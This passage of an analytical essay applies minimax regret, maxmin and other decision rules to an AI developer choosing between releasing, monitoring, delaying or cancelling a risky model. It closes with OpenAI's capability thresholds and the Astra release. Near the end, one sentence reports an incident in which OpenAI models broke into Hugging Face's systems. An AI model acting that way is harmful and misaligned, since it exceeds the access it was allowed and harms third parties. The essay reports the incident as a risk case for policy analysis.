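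- Row adjunction is independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new row should not change the choice unless the decision maker chooses it.
- Column duplication means that describing one state as two, with identical results in each, should not change the choice.
- Bonus invariance, as TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it, means that adding the same amount to every result in one state should not change the choice. Milnor used a version called column linearity.

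| Rule | Row adjunction | Column duplication | Bonus invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every state the same probability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge by the worst result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |

The doctor's choice between surveillance and treatment shows how the other two rules fail. A doctor who gives illness and health equal probabilities chooses surveillance, which has an average loss of 6, against 9 for treatment. If a textbook then divides the illness into five strains with identical consequences, the doctor gives equal probabilities to six states and chooses treatment. A doctor who judges by the worst result chooses treatment. If an unrelated bill of 20 units will arrive only if the patient stays well, whatever the doctor does, the worst losses become 20 for surveillance and 28 for treatment, so the doctor switches to surveillance.

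Neither failure looks easier to accept than violating Chernoff's condition. For a developer, bonus invariance may matter most. Many losses from advanced AI depend on the state of the world and not on this company's decision, and under minimax regret the developer does not have to estimate them.

Minimax regret also keeps a weaker form of row adjunction. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that Milnor's results hold only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every possible outcome in one state is worse than every possible outcome in another, the axioms no longer single out one rule. The running example meets this condition because, even where an unchanged release would be catastrophic, monitoring that works leaves a loss of only 5, while cancelling a safe model leaves a loss of 35. A case with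 a catastrophe that no action could prevent might not meet it.

### What Hayashi and Stoye keep

Hayashi and Stoye extended this approach to sets of probability distributions, using ex post regret. Hayashi starts with decision makers who anticipate regret and obtains minimax regret over a set of distributions as a special case. Stoye's axioms, as Halpern and Leung present them, come to this in plain words:

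- On any one menu, the decision maker can rank all the actions without contradiction, does not find them all equally good, and does not reverse a clear preference because of a tiny change in the odds.
- An action that does at least as well in every state ranks at least as high.
- If two actions are equally good, choosing between them by lot is no worse.
- If there is a fixed chance that the same outside plan will replace whatever the decision maker chooses, the ranking stays the same.
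- The menu does not affect comparisons between actions whose results are the same in every state.
- New options that are nowhere strictly best do not affect the ranking of the old ones.
- If the same range of results is available in every state, mixing an action with an equally good constant one brings no gain.

The sixth axiom is a weaker form of independence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states it in terms of choices: when options that are best in no state are added to the menu, the decision maker either chooses the same original options as before or chooses none of the original options. The restriction makes sense because these added options do not change the benchmark in any state.

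A similar condition holds for ex ante regret, with the extreme points of the credal set in place of the states. Monitoring is not the best action at either end of the developer's interval, so adding it to a menu of release, delay and cancel doesn't change the maximum regret of those three options. Only options that are best at one end of the interval can affect the choice between others, and these tend to be the most reckless and the most cautious.

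Restoring full independence removes what is distinctive about regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* considers rules that rank three or more actions by a continuous function of their regrets, where more regret never counts in an action's favour. Any such rule that satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that improving a third option in one state can add the same amount to the regrets of two others in that state. Under independence, this addition cannot change which of the two ranks higher, so only the differences between their regrets can matter. The rule must therefore give each state's regret a constant weight, and these weights act as probabilities.

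Stoye proposes using this connection to detect ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If a developer has a single value of *p*, adding release as an option never makes it switch between monitoring and delay, unless *p* is exactly 5% and the two are equally good. Such a switch is therefore evidence that the developer has no single value. On this view, the failure of independence results from having several estimates rather than from a mistake in reasoning. But the test can miss ambiguity, because someone using maxmin expected utility may have an equally wide credal set and never violate independence. It can also indicate ambiguity where there is none, since people sometimes change their minds because of how a list presents the options.

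### Are forgone opportunities a real cost?

The usual defence of minimax regret is that a new option changes what the decision maker gives up. If the developer could release the model unchanged, delaying it when *p* is 0.1% would forgo 14.3 units instead of 9.8. Manski argues that satisfying independence is not a virtue in itself, so violating it is not a sound reason to reject the rule.

This defence explains why regrets rise but not why the choice reverses. Adding the option to release unchanged raises the regret of both monitoring and delay by 4.5 units at the low end. A developer who averaged the regrets at the two ends would count the same forgone opportunity and still prefer delay by 0.1 units on all four menus. The choice reverses because minimax regret uses only each action's maximum regret, and the extra 4.5 units raise that maximum for delay but not for monitoring.

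The defence works better for a group. Savage gives the example of a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is available, and compromises on duck. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.1% gives up more by accepting a delay if the company could have released the model unchanged, and a compromise can reasonably take account of that. However, each adviser then has a reason to propose an extreme option, because it strengthens their complaint against every other option.

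### Who decides what is feasible

It would be less worrying that the set of options affects the choice if the facts determined what the options were. Manski writes that decision theorists commonly treat the set of available actions as predetermined. That assumption suits a doctor choosing between established treatments, but an AI developer has much more freedom to decide what counts as an option.

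Cancelling is the clearest case. Executives might leave it off the menu, saying that investors would never allow it. The developer then chooses monitoring from the remaining options of release, monitoring and delay. Of the four menus in the table, only this one leads to monitoring, and a company eager to release could easily defend it.

The executives could also keep monitoring as the choice without removing the option to cancel, by raising its estimated cost. Adding that option changes the choice from monitoring to delay only if its estimated cost is below 40.7 units, so an estimate of 42 instead of 35 would be enough. Nobody would discover the error, because the company would never cancel and learn the actual cost.

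Suppose all the leading companies could pause together, which would cost this developer 25 units and eliminate the risk. If this option replaces cancel on the menu, the maximum regrets are 75 for releasing, 30 for monitoring, 20 for delay and 24 for the joint pause. Delay has the lowest maximum regret, so the developer delays alone, but only because the joint pause is on the menu. If its lawyers then advise that competition law forbids the joint pause, it monitors instead.

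A single company can only propose a joint pause, though, and it does not know whether rivals will accept. Suppose proposing adds no loss and the developer delays alone if rivals refuse. With a 10% chance of acceptance, the lowest expected loss at *p* = 10% falls only from 45 to 43. Monitoring then has a maximum regret of 12, against 14.3 for delay, so it remains the choice. Delay becomes the choice once the chance of acceptance exceeds 21.5%. Evidence can bear on whether the chance is that high, but if the advisers also disagree about it, their highest estimate determines the choice.

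Listing every feasible action does not solve the problem either, because many feasible actions are reckless. Suppose the developer could launch the model everywhere at once with no limits on use, gaining 70 units but quadrupling the risk. At *p* = 10%, this action has an expected loss of 330 and a regret of 295, which is its maximum. But at *p* = 0.1%, it changes the best available result from a loss of 1 to a gain of 66. The original four actions now have maximum regrets of 67 for releasing unchanged, 71.5 for monitoring, 81.3 for delay and 101 for cancelling. The developer therefore releases the model unchanged, which is 55 units worse than delay if *p* is 10%. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves the general result that, for any option that is uniquely best in some scenario, a possible addition to the menu would make minimax regret select that option.

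The paper raises the concern that firms could exploit this when planners choose between their projects. In one example, a planner can build any combination of three projects. With only X and Y on offer, minimax regret selects both. If a firm also offers Z, the planner builds only Y. Z changes the choice even though it isn't built, because Y and Z together would do so well in one scenario that building X and Y looks worse by comparison.

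As one remedy, the paper considers comparing each option with the median option in each scenario instead of the best, so that extreme additions have less influence. In the developer's case, adding the reckless launch would move the choice from delay to monitoring, but not to an unchanged release. But the result no longer measures how far the developer falls short of what it could have achieved, and someone could still shift the median by adding several similar options.

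The developer should settle the menu, like the edges of the credal set, before it calculates any regrets, and it should let people who do not gain from an early release choose the menu. It should exclude an action like the reckless launch only for a reason it would also apply to the other actions, such as a legal limit on risk. It should also publish the choice under each reasonable menu. If leaving out cancel changes the choice from delay to monitoring, outsiders can then ask why cancelling was impossible.

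## Randomising and dividing effort between interventions

So far the developer has had to commit to one action, but it could also randomise. In a mixed action, the developer assigns a probability to each action on the menu and draws one to carry out. The mixed action's regret under a distribution is the average of the actions' regrets, weighted by those assigned probabilities.

Mixing helps when two actions have their largest regrets at opposite ends of the interval. Delay has its largest regret, 14.3, at *p* = 0.1%, and monitoring has its largest, 20, at *p* = 10%. If the developer delays with probability *t* and otherwise monitors, then

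regret at 0.1% = 14.3*t* + 4.5(1 − *t*) = 4.5 + 9.8*t*

regret at 10% = 10*t* + 20(1 − *t*) = 20 − 10*t*.

The first rises with *t* and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *t* = 15.5/19.8, or 0.783. Both regrets are then 12.2. The mixture's regret is an average of convex functions, so it is also convex and never exceeds 12.2 between the ends. The developer's expected shortfall is therefore at most 12.2 whatever *p* is, compared with 14.3 for delay alone.

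### Manski's formula for two actions

For a menu of two actions, Manski gives a general formula. Call the actions *a* and *b*. Let *M*(*a*) be the most by which *a* beats *b* anywhere in the credal set, and *M*(*b*) the most by which *b* beats *a*. Suppose the developer picks *b* with probability δ. Where *a* is better, the developer goes wrong only if the draw gives *b*, so its regret is at most δ × *M*(*a*). Where *b* is better, its regret is at most (1 − δ) × *M*(*b*). These limits are equal when

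δ = *M*(*b*) / [*M*(*a*) + *M*(*b*)],

and the maximum regret is then *M*(*a*) × *M*(*b*) / [*M*(*a*) + *M*(*b*)]. This is always less than both *M*(*a*) and *M*(*b*), so whenever either action could turn out to be the better one, minimax regret calls for a mixture. Someone who minimises expected loss under a single distribution never needs to mix, because the average of two expected losses cannot be lower than both.

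If the developer can only release the model unchanged or cancel it, releasing could turn out better by up to 34 units, or cancelling by up to 65. Under the formula, the developer cancels with probability 65/99, or 66%, which lowers the maximum regret from 34 to 22.3. But this leaves a 34% chance that the developer releases, without precautions, a model that may have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

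If monitoring and delay are the only options, their maximum regrets are 10 and 9.8, so the developer delays with probability 50.5%. The full menu raises this to 78.3%, mainly because the option to cancel adds 10 units to the regret of both actions at the high end of the risk range, where delay does better. The two-action formula therefore doesn't work for a pair taken from a larger menu. Using it with the full-menu maximum regrets of 20 for monitoring and 14.3 for delay would give delay a probability of 58% and a maximum regret of 14.2, which loses almost all the benefit of mixing.

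Mixing makes the choice less sensitive to added options. When the developer had to choose one action, adding an unchanged release as an alternative to monitoring and delay switched the choice from delay to monitoring. With mixing, the same addition lowers the probability of delay from 50.5% to 27.8%.

Manski also writes the formula using upper and lower bounds on each treatment's results, which assumes that one treatment could do as well as possible while the other does as badly as possible. In the developer's case, the same *p* determines both results. Monitoring has an expected loss between 5.5 and 55, and delay between 15.3 and 45. If these losses could vary independently, delay could be 39.5 units worse than monitoring, but because they depend on the same *p*, it is at most 9.8 units worse.

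### A game against an opponent

The problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent picks a distribution from the credal set to maximise the developer's regret. If the developer has to name one action, the opponent responds with the distribution that maximises regret for that action, so no pair of choices is stable. If the opponent picks 10%, the developer cancels the release. The opponent then switches to 0.1%, the developer releases the model unchanged, and the opponent returns to 10%.

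When both sides can randomise, the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The developer delays with probability 0.783 and monitors with probability 0.217. The opponent chooses a risk of 10% with probability of about 0.495 and a risk of 0.1% with the remaining 0.505.

| Developer's choice | Regret at *p* = 0.1% | Regret at *p* = 10% | Average regret under the opponent's weights |
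|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 65 | 32.2 |
| Add monitoring | 4.5 | 20 | 12.2 |
| Delay for safety work | 14.3 | 10 | 12.2 |
| Cancel | 34 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Delay 78.3%, monitoring 21.7% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The opponent cannot gain by changing its weights, because the mixture has the same regret at both ends and no more in between. The developer cannot gain either, because every action, and therefore every mixture, has an average regret of at least 12.2 against these weights. Any mixture must then have a regret of at least 12.2 at one of the ends, so no other mixture has a smaller maximum regret.

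The opponent's average probability is 0.495 × 10% + 0.505 × 0.1% = 5%, at which monitoring and delay each have an expected loss of 30. The developer would prefer delay if the average were higher and monitoring if it were lower. In either case, the developer would stop mixing the two, and the opponent could exploit that.

The developer's mixture therefore minimises expected loss at *p* = 5%, so its regret there is zero. The figure of 12.2 arises because the opponent picks either 0.1% or 10%, never 5%. Someone who knew which value the opponent had picked would have an expected loss of 1 or 35, respectively. Under the opponent's weights these average 17.8, which is 12.2 less than the developer's expected loss of 30.

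The probability of 0.783 comes only from requiring regret to be equal at both ends of the range. The developer could not find it by adopting 5% as its estimate, because monitoring, delay and every mixture of the two are equally good at that estimate.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, analyse a similar game in which a "bookie" picks the distribution and the agent tries to minimise expected loss. They prove that in equilibrium the agent's choice is best under the average of the bookie's distributions. If the credal set is convex, the bookie can simply pick that average, because expected loss under an average distribution equals the average of the expected losses. With ex ante regret, picking the average would reduce the opponent's winnings from 12.2 to zero.

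Ex post regret is linear in *p*, so it behaves like expected loss. The best mixture is then about 88% cancelling and 12% delaying, which lowers the maximum regret from 35.0 to 32.7. The opponent can force a regret of 32.7 by setting *p* to 6.7%, where cancelling and delaying are equally good.

### When the developer can divide its effort

A developer that dislikes leaving a decision to chance may be able to divide its effort between the interventions instead, in the same proportions as the mixture. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half of it. This division is not possible for a single patient, who can take only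 one treatment.

The formula is the same as before, except that δ is the fraction of people who receive treatment *b*. An advantage of dividing is that the guarantee no longer depends on a random draw. A developer deciding about one model looks more like the patient than the agency, unless it can release the model in stages. Suppose it gives 21.7% of its customers the monitored model now and makes the other 78.3% wait for the safety work. If cost and risk are both proportional to the number of customers, the regret is 12.2 at both ends of the interval, the same as for the lottery.

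Although the cost may well divide like this, the risk may not. The planning problems in Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* assume individualistic treatment, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. But a catastrophe caused by an early customer would also harm those still waiting. If a fifth of the customers were enough to create the whole risk of a monitored release, perhaps because one of them could steal the model, the divided release would have a regret of 27.8 at *p* = 10%, which is worse than monitoring for everyone or delaying for everyone.

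Even a small departure from proportionality can remove the benefit of splitting. The proportional split leaves 34.3% of the risk of an unchanged release. If it left more than 36.5%, its maximum regret would exceed 14.3, the figure for delay alone. The developer would need to know the effect of partial access quite precisely before relying on this argument.

The proportional calculation can also underrate early access for customers whom the developer has vetted, since they may account for much less than their share of the risk. Anthropic has limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep pace, according to a company filing cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The reason for such a policy is that the first users are safer or easier to watch, not that there are fewer of them.

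Research budgets are easier to divide. Suppose one of two safety techniques will work and the developer does not know which. If progress is proportional to spending, an even split guarantees half the progress that spending the whole budget on the right technique would produce. Under diminishing returns, it guarantees more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that halving the compute for capability research slows it only to about 71% of its original pace. If safety research behaved similarly, an even split would guarantee about 71% of the best possible progress, while spending the whole budget on a technique chosen by coin toss would give an expected 50%. But if neither technique produced anything on less than 60% of the budget, the even split would achieve nothing and the coin toss would be better.

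So the lottery and the division are equivalent only when costs and benefits are proportional. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) shows that minimising maximum regret still leads to divided allocations in a large class of problems where welfare is not linear, though the fractions may differ from those in the simple formula.

A regulator could tell some companies to delay and allow others to release with monitoring. Like staged access, this treats similar parties differently. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025), which shares its title with an earlier work, considers whether a society that prefers equal treatment might reject this. The objection seems stronger against a regulator than against a company choosing its first customers, because the delayed companies could lose their market to those allowed to release.

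If the developer expects to learn *p* shortly before the release, it can do better by preparing more than one action. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who prepare a few policies and select one once they know which model of the environment is correct. In its tests, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. A developer who prepared both monitoring and cancellation, and chose between them after learning *p*, would have a maximum regret of 4.5. This works only if the developer learns *p* in time, whereas mixing requires no new information.

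### Drawing lots for a single irreversible decision

If the developer can neither divide the release nor learn *p* in time, only the lottery remains. The lottery has a maximum expected regret of 12.2 before the draw. Afterwards the developer either delays, with the same maximum regret of 14.3 as choosing delay outright, or monitors, with a higher maximum regret of 20.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, give a reason for disliking such draws. Someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing tosses a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. Either way, they don't know the odds of their bet, so the toss has not protected them. Akita and Nakamura distinguish this from randomising after the state is settled, which can even out results across states. A developer who judged each outcome of the draw by its own worst case would value the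 mixture at 0.783 × 14.3 + 0.217 × 20 = 15.5, and would prefer delay.

The figure of 15.5 is correct if an opponent sees the draw before picking *p*. If the danger is a hidden flaw, however, the model already has or lacks it when the developer draws, and the draw cannot change that. It is therefore reasonable to evaluate the whole lottery at each value of *p*, which gives 12.2. This argument justifies the lottery as a plan, but that may not matter to people harmed by the action it selects.

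Many people do not hedge with a coin toss even when the timing is right. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants were told that the coin toss would come after the balls had been drawn and revealed. Even so, 37% at first made a choice inconsistent with every model of ambiguity aversion, and 23% still did after watching two advice videos. This suggests that a board might have trouble explaining a lottery to the public, though it does not refute the mathematics.

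The benefit is also small here, and it depends on which estimate of *p* is right. Compared with delay, the mixture lowers regret by 2.1 units if *p* is 0.1%, but if *p* is 10% it raises regret by 2.2 units and increases the probability of catastrophe from 3% to 3.4%. An adviser who believes the high estimate can fairly object that the mixture reduces the largest regret by making the dangerous case worse.

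Sampling noise in the evidence can sometimes make a planner's choice random enough that deliberate randomisation is unnecessary. Opocher describes a result of Stoye's for a planner with experimental data whose relevance is uncertain. When that uncertainty is small compared with the sampling noise, the planner minimises maximum regret by following the experiment's result. The planner needs to randomise deliberately only when the uncertainty is larger.

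A developer that draws lots has to accept the result. If the draw selects monitoring and the developer applies the rule again, it has the same reason to draw a second time, and redrawing until the result is delay amounts to choosing delay. Treating each delay as temporary creates the opposite problem. A developer that set out to delay with a probability of 78%, but drew again every quarter with the same probabilities, would have a 62% chance of releasing the model within four draws.

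## How other decision rules treat the same set of estimates

A developer who does not want to choose at random, or who rejects regret as a measure, can apply other rules to the same interval for *p*. These rules lead to different choices in the running example. The last column adds the earlier backfire distribution, in which a less careful rival steps in if the developer delays or cancels.

| Rule | Choice when *p* is 0.1% to 10% | Choice with the rival added |
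|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (ex ante) | Delay | Monitoring |
| Maxmin expected utility | Cancel | Monitoring |
| Expected loss at the midpoint, 5.05% | Delay, by 0.1 units | Monitoring, unless the rival has almost no weight |
| Expected loss at the geometric mean, 1% | Release and monitoring tie | Monitoring, if the rival has any weight |
| Maximality | Any of the four | Any of the four |
| E-admissibility | Any of the four | Any of the four |

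Every rule starts from the same expected losses, so more arithmetic will not settle the disagreement.

### Judging each action by its worst expected loss

Under maxmin expected utility, the developer chooses the action whose highest expected loss over the credal set is lowest. The highest expected losses are 100 for releasing unchanged, 55 for monitoring, 45 for delay and 35 for cancelling, so the developer cancels. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989.

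Maxmin's main attraction is that it caps expected loss, at 35 units in this case. Minimax regret limits only the shortfall from the best action, so it offers less protection against losses too large to survive. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes maxmin as the best anyone can do against an opponent who picks the distribution to minimise their gain. This partly fits a model that criminals want to misuse, because they will look for its weakest safeguard, but no opponent decides whether the model has a hidden flaw.

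The main objection to maxmin is that it ignores how much the developer loses through caution when the risk is low. The developer would still cancel if cancelling meant losing 44 units instead of 35. If *p* were really 0.1%, it would then have given up 44 units to avoid an expected loss of 1. A developer who minimised maximum regret would add monitoring instead, because cancelling would have a maximum regret of 43. Maxmin depends more heavily on the worst case than minimax regret does, although critics accuse minimax regret of fixing on it. With the original four actions, the developer cancels under maxmin once the upper end of the interval passes 6.7%, compared with 18% under minimax regret.

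Adding the rival raises the highest expected loss of delaying to 75 and of cancelling to 95, so the developer adds monitoring. It would switch even if the rival were less dangerous than the example assumes. Suppose the rival's model still poses some risk of catastrophe when the developer delays or cancels. The developer stops cancelling once that risk is above 1%, because the highest expected loss of cancelling then exceeds 45, and stops delaying once the risk is above 4%. Under maxmin, the developer therefore cancels only if doing so removes nearly all the danger.

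### Precaution in law

Lawyers have a similar debate about regulation. In a 2020 article, *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that avoiding the worst case is usually a bad basis for policy because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes an exception when regulators cannot assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Even then, he warns, the exception is harder to apply if preventing the catastrophe would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

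A developer with no agreed way to weigh its estimates comes close to meeting Sunstein's first condition, and a loss of 1,000 units meets the second. His warning barely applies in the running example, where cancelling loses only 35 units. It matters more for real AI systems, because people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI often also expect great medical and economic benefits if it goes well.

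Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They combine states' duty to protect the right to life with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. They stress that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. On their argument, a state would not have to wait for its advisers to agree on *p* before acting.

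But a duty to act does not determine which action to take. Monitoring, delay and cancellation are all preventive measures, and the principle as Druzin and colleagues state it does not rank them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls the precautionary principle "practically indeterminate" for extreme risks. The case with the rival is an example, because both releasing the model and holding it back could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. This objection is weaker against maxmin, which gives a definite answer once someone has specified the credal set.

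Phillips-Robins wants American agencies to use cost-benefit analysis with numerical probabilities instead. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think such numbers mislead people about pandemics, nuclear war or domination by robots. Phillips-Robins replies that nobody can avoid acting as if they had probabilities. An agency must either regulate or not, just as someone at a crossing must either walk or wait. But, as in the earlier dispute over sharp probabilities, acting does not determine a single value of *p*, so a cost-benefit analyst, who needs one, must get it another way.

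### Averaging the estimates

The simplest way to get a single estimate from the interval is to take an average. As the table shows, using the midpoint leads to delay, while the geometric mean leaves releasing and monitoring tied.

A developer who thinks that 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should use the midpoint. Using the geometric mean amounts to giving the higher estimate a weight of only one in eleven. That might be reasonable if the adviser who gave the higher estimate had a poor record, but the developer should then explain the weight instead of presenting the geometric mean as neutral.

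Averaging has advantages over the rules that use only the extreme estimates. It ranks every action, and adding an option never changes the order of the others. It also uses all the estimates. If three advisers put *p* at 0.1%, 2% and 10%, the average is about 4.0% and the developer adds monitoring. If new evidence moves the second adviser from 2% to 6%, the average rises to about 5.4% and the developer delays. Under both maxmin and minimax regret, this change would make no difference to the decision.

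Averaging the estimates gives false precision, since the developer would switch from delay to monitoring if the average fell from 5.05% to just below 5%. Troffaes makes a similar complaint using a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The best of six bets changes at 40% and again at about 67%, so anyone who picks a probability arbitrarily also picks the bet arbitrarily.

The rival makes this problem worse, because the interval's midpoint doesn't help determine how much weight to give the rival distribution. If the developer gives that distribution a weight of *w* and the midpoint the rest, delay's advantage of 0.1 units has weight 1 − *w* and its disadvantage of 45 units has weight *w*, so monitoring is better once *w* is above 0.22%. The decision can therefore depend on whether a rival's reckless response deserves a weight of 0.1% or 0.3%, which few people could say.

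Phillips-Robins accepts that numbers are a weak basis for decisions when they combine very low probabilities with very large losses, and proposes that agencies also give a detailed written justification. Readers could then see how fragile the calculation was. But officials would still need to decide what to do when that justification favoured one action and the numbers another.

### Rules that leave the choice open

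The developer could instead accept that its estimates do not single out one best action. Under maximality, it rejects an action only if one other action has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces this idea to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Under E-admissibility, which Troffaes credits to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi, the developer keeps an action only if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set.

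E-admissibility and maximality both permit all four actions. Each action is strictly best for some estimate in the interval, so it is E-admissible. It is also maximal, because no other action is better across the whole interval.

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options. In Troffaes's coin example, one option pays 2.35 for certain, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Maximality permits the certain payment because neither bet beats it at every admissible probability of heads. E-admissibility rules it out because at each of those probabilities one of the bets is better. Troffaes suspects that maximality is too lenient here. Choosing the second option with 80% probability and the third with 20% gives an expected payment of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the certain 2.35.

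Minimax regret can have the same fault. If the fixed loss from delay were 17.5 units instead of 15, delay would not have the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*. A developer using minimax regret and limited to single actions would still choose it, because its maximum regret would be 16.8, compared with 20 for monitoring. A lottery with a 60% chance of monitoring and a 40% chance of cancelling would have an expected loss of 17 + 300*p*, half a unit below delay at every value of *p*. So a developer who uses minimax regret should also check whether a mixture of other actions would have a lower expected loss at every value of *p*.

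The best argument for these permissive rules is that when the evidence supports several actions, a single recommendation hides a judgement that someone had to add. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify another problem with forcing an answer. Human raters who help train language models must often pick the better of two replies, even when they cannot compare them. A rater who cannot compare them may pick one reply today and the other tomorrow, and a system that learns from the choices may then model the rater as irrational. A board that had to choose between monitoring and delay at every meeting could look inconsistent for the same reason.

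Permissive rules also show which evidence would help. Troffaes points out that better information never enlarges the set of permitted actions. Maxmin, by contrast, usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. If the developer learned that *p* was at most 4%, only releasing and monitoring would remain permitted. If it learned instead that *p* was more than 1%, it could reject an unchanged release.

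Until then, the developer has to choose without guidance. A manager who wants to release the model unchanged can call that choice permissible as long as the credal set includes one value of *p* below 1%, even if it also includes values close to 100%. Adding the rival or any other distribution to the set never rules out a permitted action. Maximality and E-admissibility work better as a first filter than as a complete decision procedure, and in the running example they don't rule out any options.

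### Regulating a firm that knows more than the regulator

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses worst-case reasoning to advise a regulator. In the model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful. A firm decides how far to develop it, cannot undo any development, and learns privately about its safety along the way. The firm takes more risk than the regulator would like, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything.

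For each policy, the regulator calculates the expected payoff if the firm learns in the least favourable way. It then chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. In the original version of the paper, the best policy is a fixed fee with a hard limit on development.

In an example separate from the running one, a technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Society gains 4 units from a limited release if the technology is beneficial and loses 2 if it is harmful. With a full release, it gains 10 or loses 12. The firm receives all the benefits but bears only half the harm. Without further information, society's expected result is a gain of 1 unit from a limited release and a loss of 1 from a full one, while the firm's is a gain of 1.5 from a limited release and 2 from a full one. The firm would therefore choose a full release, even though a limited one is better for society.

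Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy allows only the limited release and charges a fee of 1.5, which equals the firm's whole expected gain from that release. The chance to learn something can only make taking part more attractive, so the firm always pays. The fee is the same however far the firm goes, so it does not affect when the firm stops. A firm that stops before the limit must have become quite pessimistic, and the more cautious regulator would then want it to stop too. The limit is needed when the firm becomes confident enough to continue but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator.

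The guarantee concerns payoff, not regret. We can assume the firm will either learn nothing or learn the truth during the limited release, and compare society's expected payoffs, excluding the fee.

| Policy | Firm learns nothing | Firm learns the truth | Lowest payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No limit | −1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

The limit has the higher guaranteed payoff, but having no limit has the smaller maximum regret. If the firm learns the truth, it proceeds to a full release only when the technology is beneficial. The limit prevents this, so society loses 3 units. A regulator who looks only at the lowest payoff ignores that loss. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that the regulator would want to relax the limit for a firm with strong evidence of safety, but the regulator cannot tell such a firm from one that is only slightly more optimistic.

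They write that robustness is often not a good guide to policy, but defend it for risky technologies because the worst case is realistic. A firm that has seen no disaster becomes more confident, and may keep developing a dangerous technology with just enough confidence to justify each step. In one of their examples, society has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and the regulator taxes each further step of development at a constant rate. As the scope for development grows, the worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without limit if it is 1.4.

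Losses that large would usually justify a limit under minimax regret too. If a full release of a harmful technology caused society a loss of 22 units and the firm bore only a tenth of the harm, the maximum regret would be 7 without a limit and 3 with one. The two measures conflict mainly when the harm is moderate and the firm may learn something valuable.

In the paper's November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo no longer count tax revenue as a benefit. Their recommended policy then needs no fee, and its limit changes with the regulator's own information. They also prove that no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in some. This does not show that the policy minimizes maximum regret, because a policy with this property can still fall far short of the best one in a particular case.

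### Capability thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks rarely set a fixed limit on development. They more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. Its highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

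On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its then-unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) justifies stronger safeguards throughout training by citing this finding and a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

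On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It had held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI now judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and planned to release Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

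The first step resembles worst-case reasoning, because OpenAI acted on a possibility it could not rule out. The threshold did not determine what to do next, and OpenAI then assessed whether its planned release was safe enough. Minimax regret would instead compare that release with a longer delay, a narrower release and no release.

Such a comparison would need estimates of the harm from releasing too early, which could help attackers, and from holding back too long, which could deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws first. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these interruptions could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* does not quantify these losses or the remaining risk of catastrophe.

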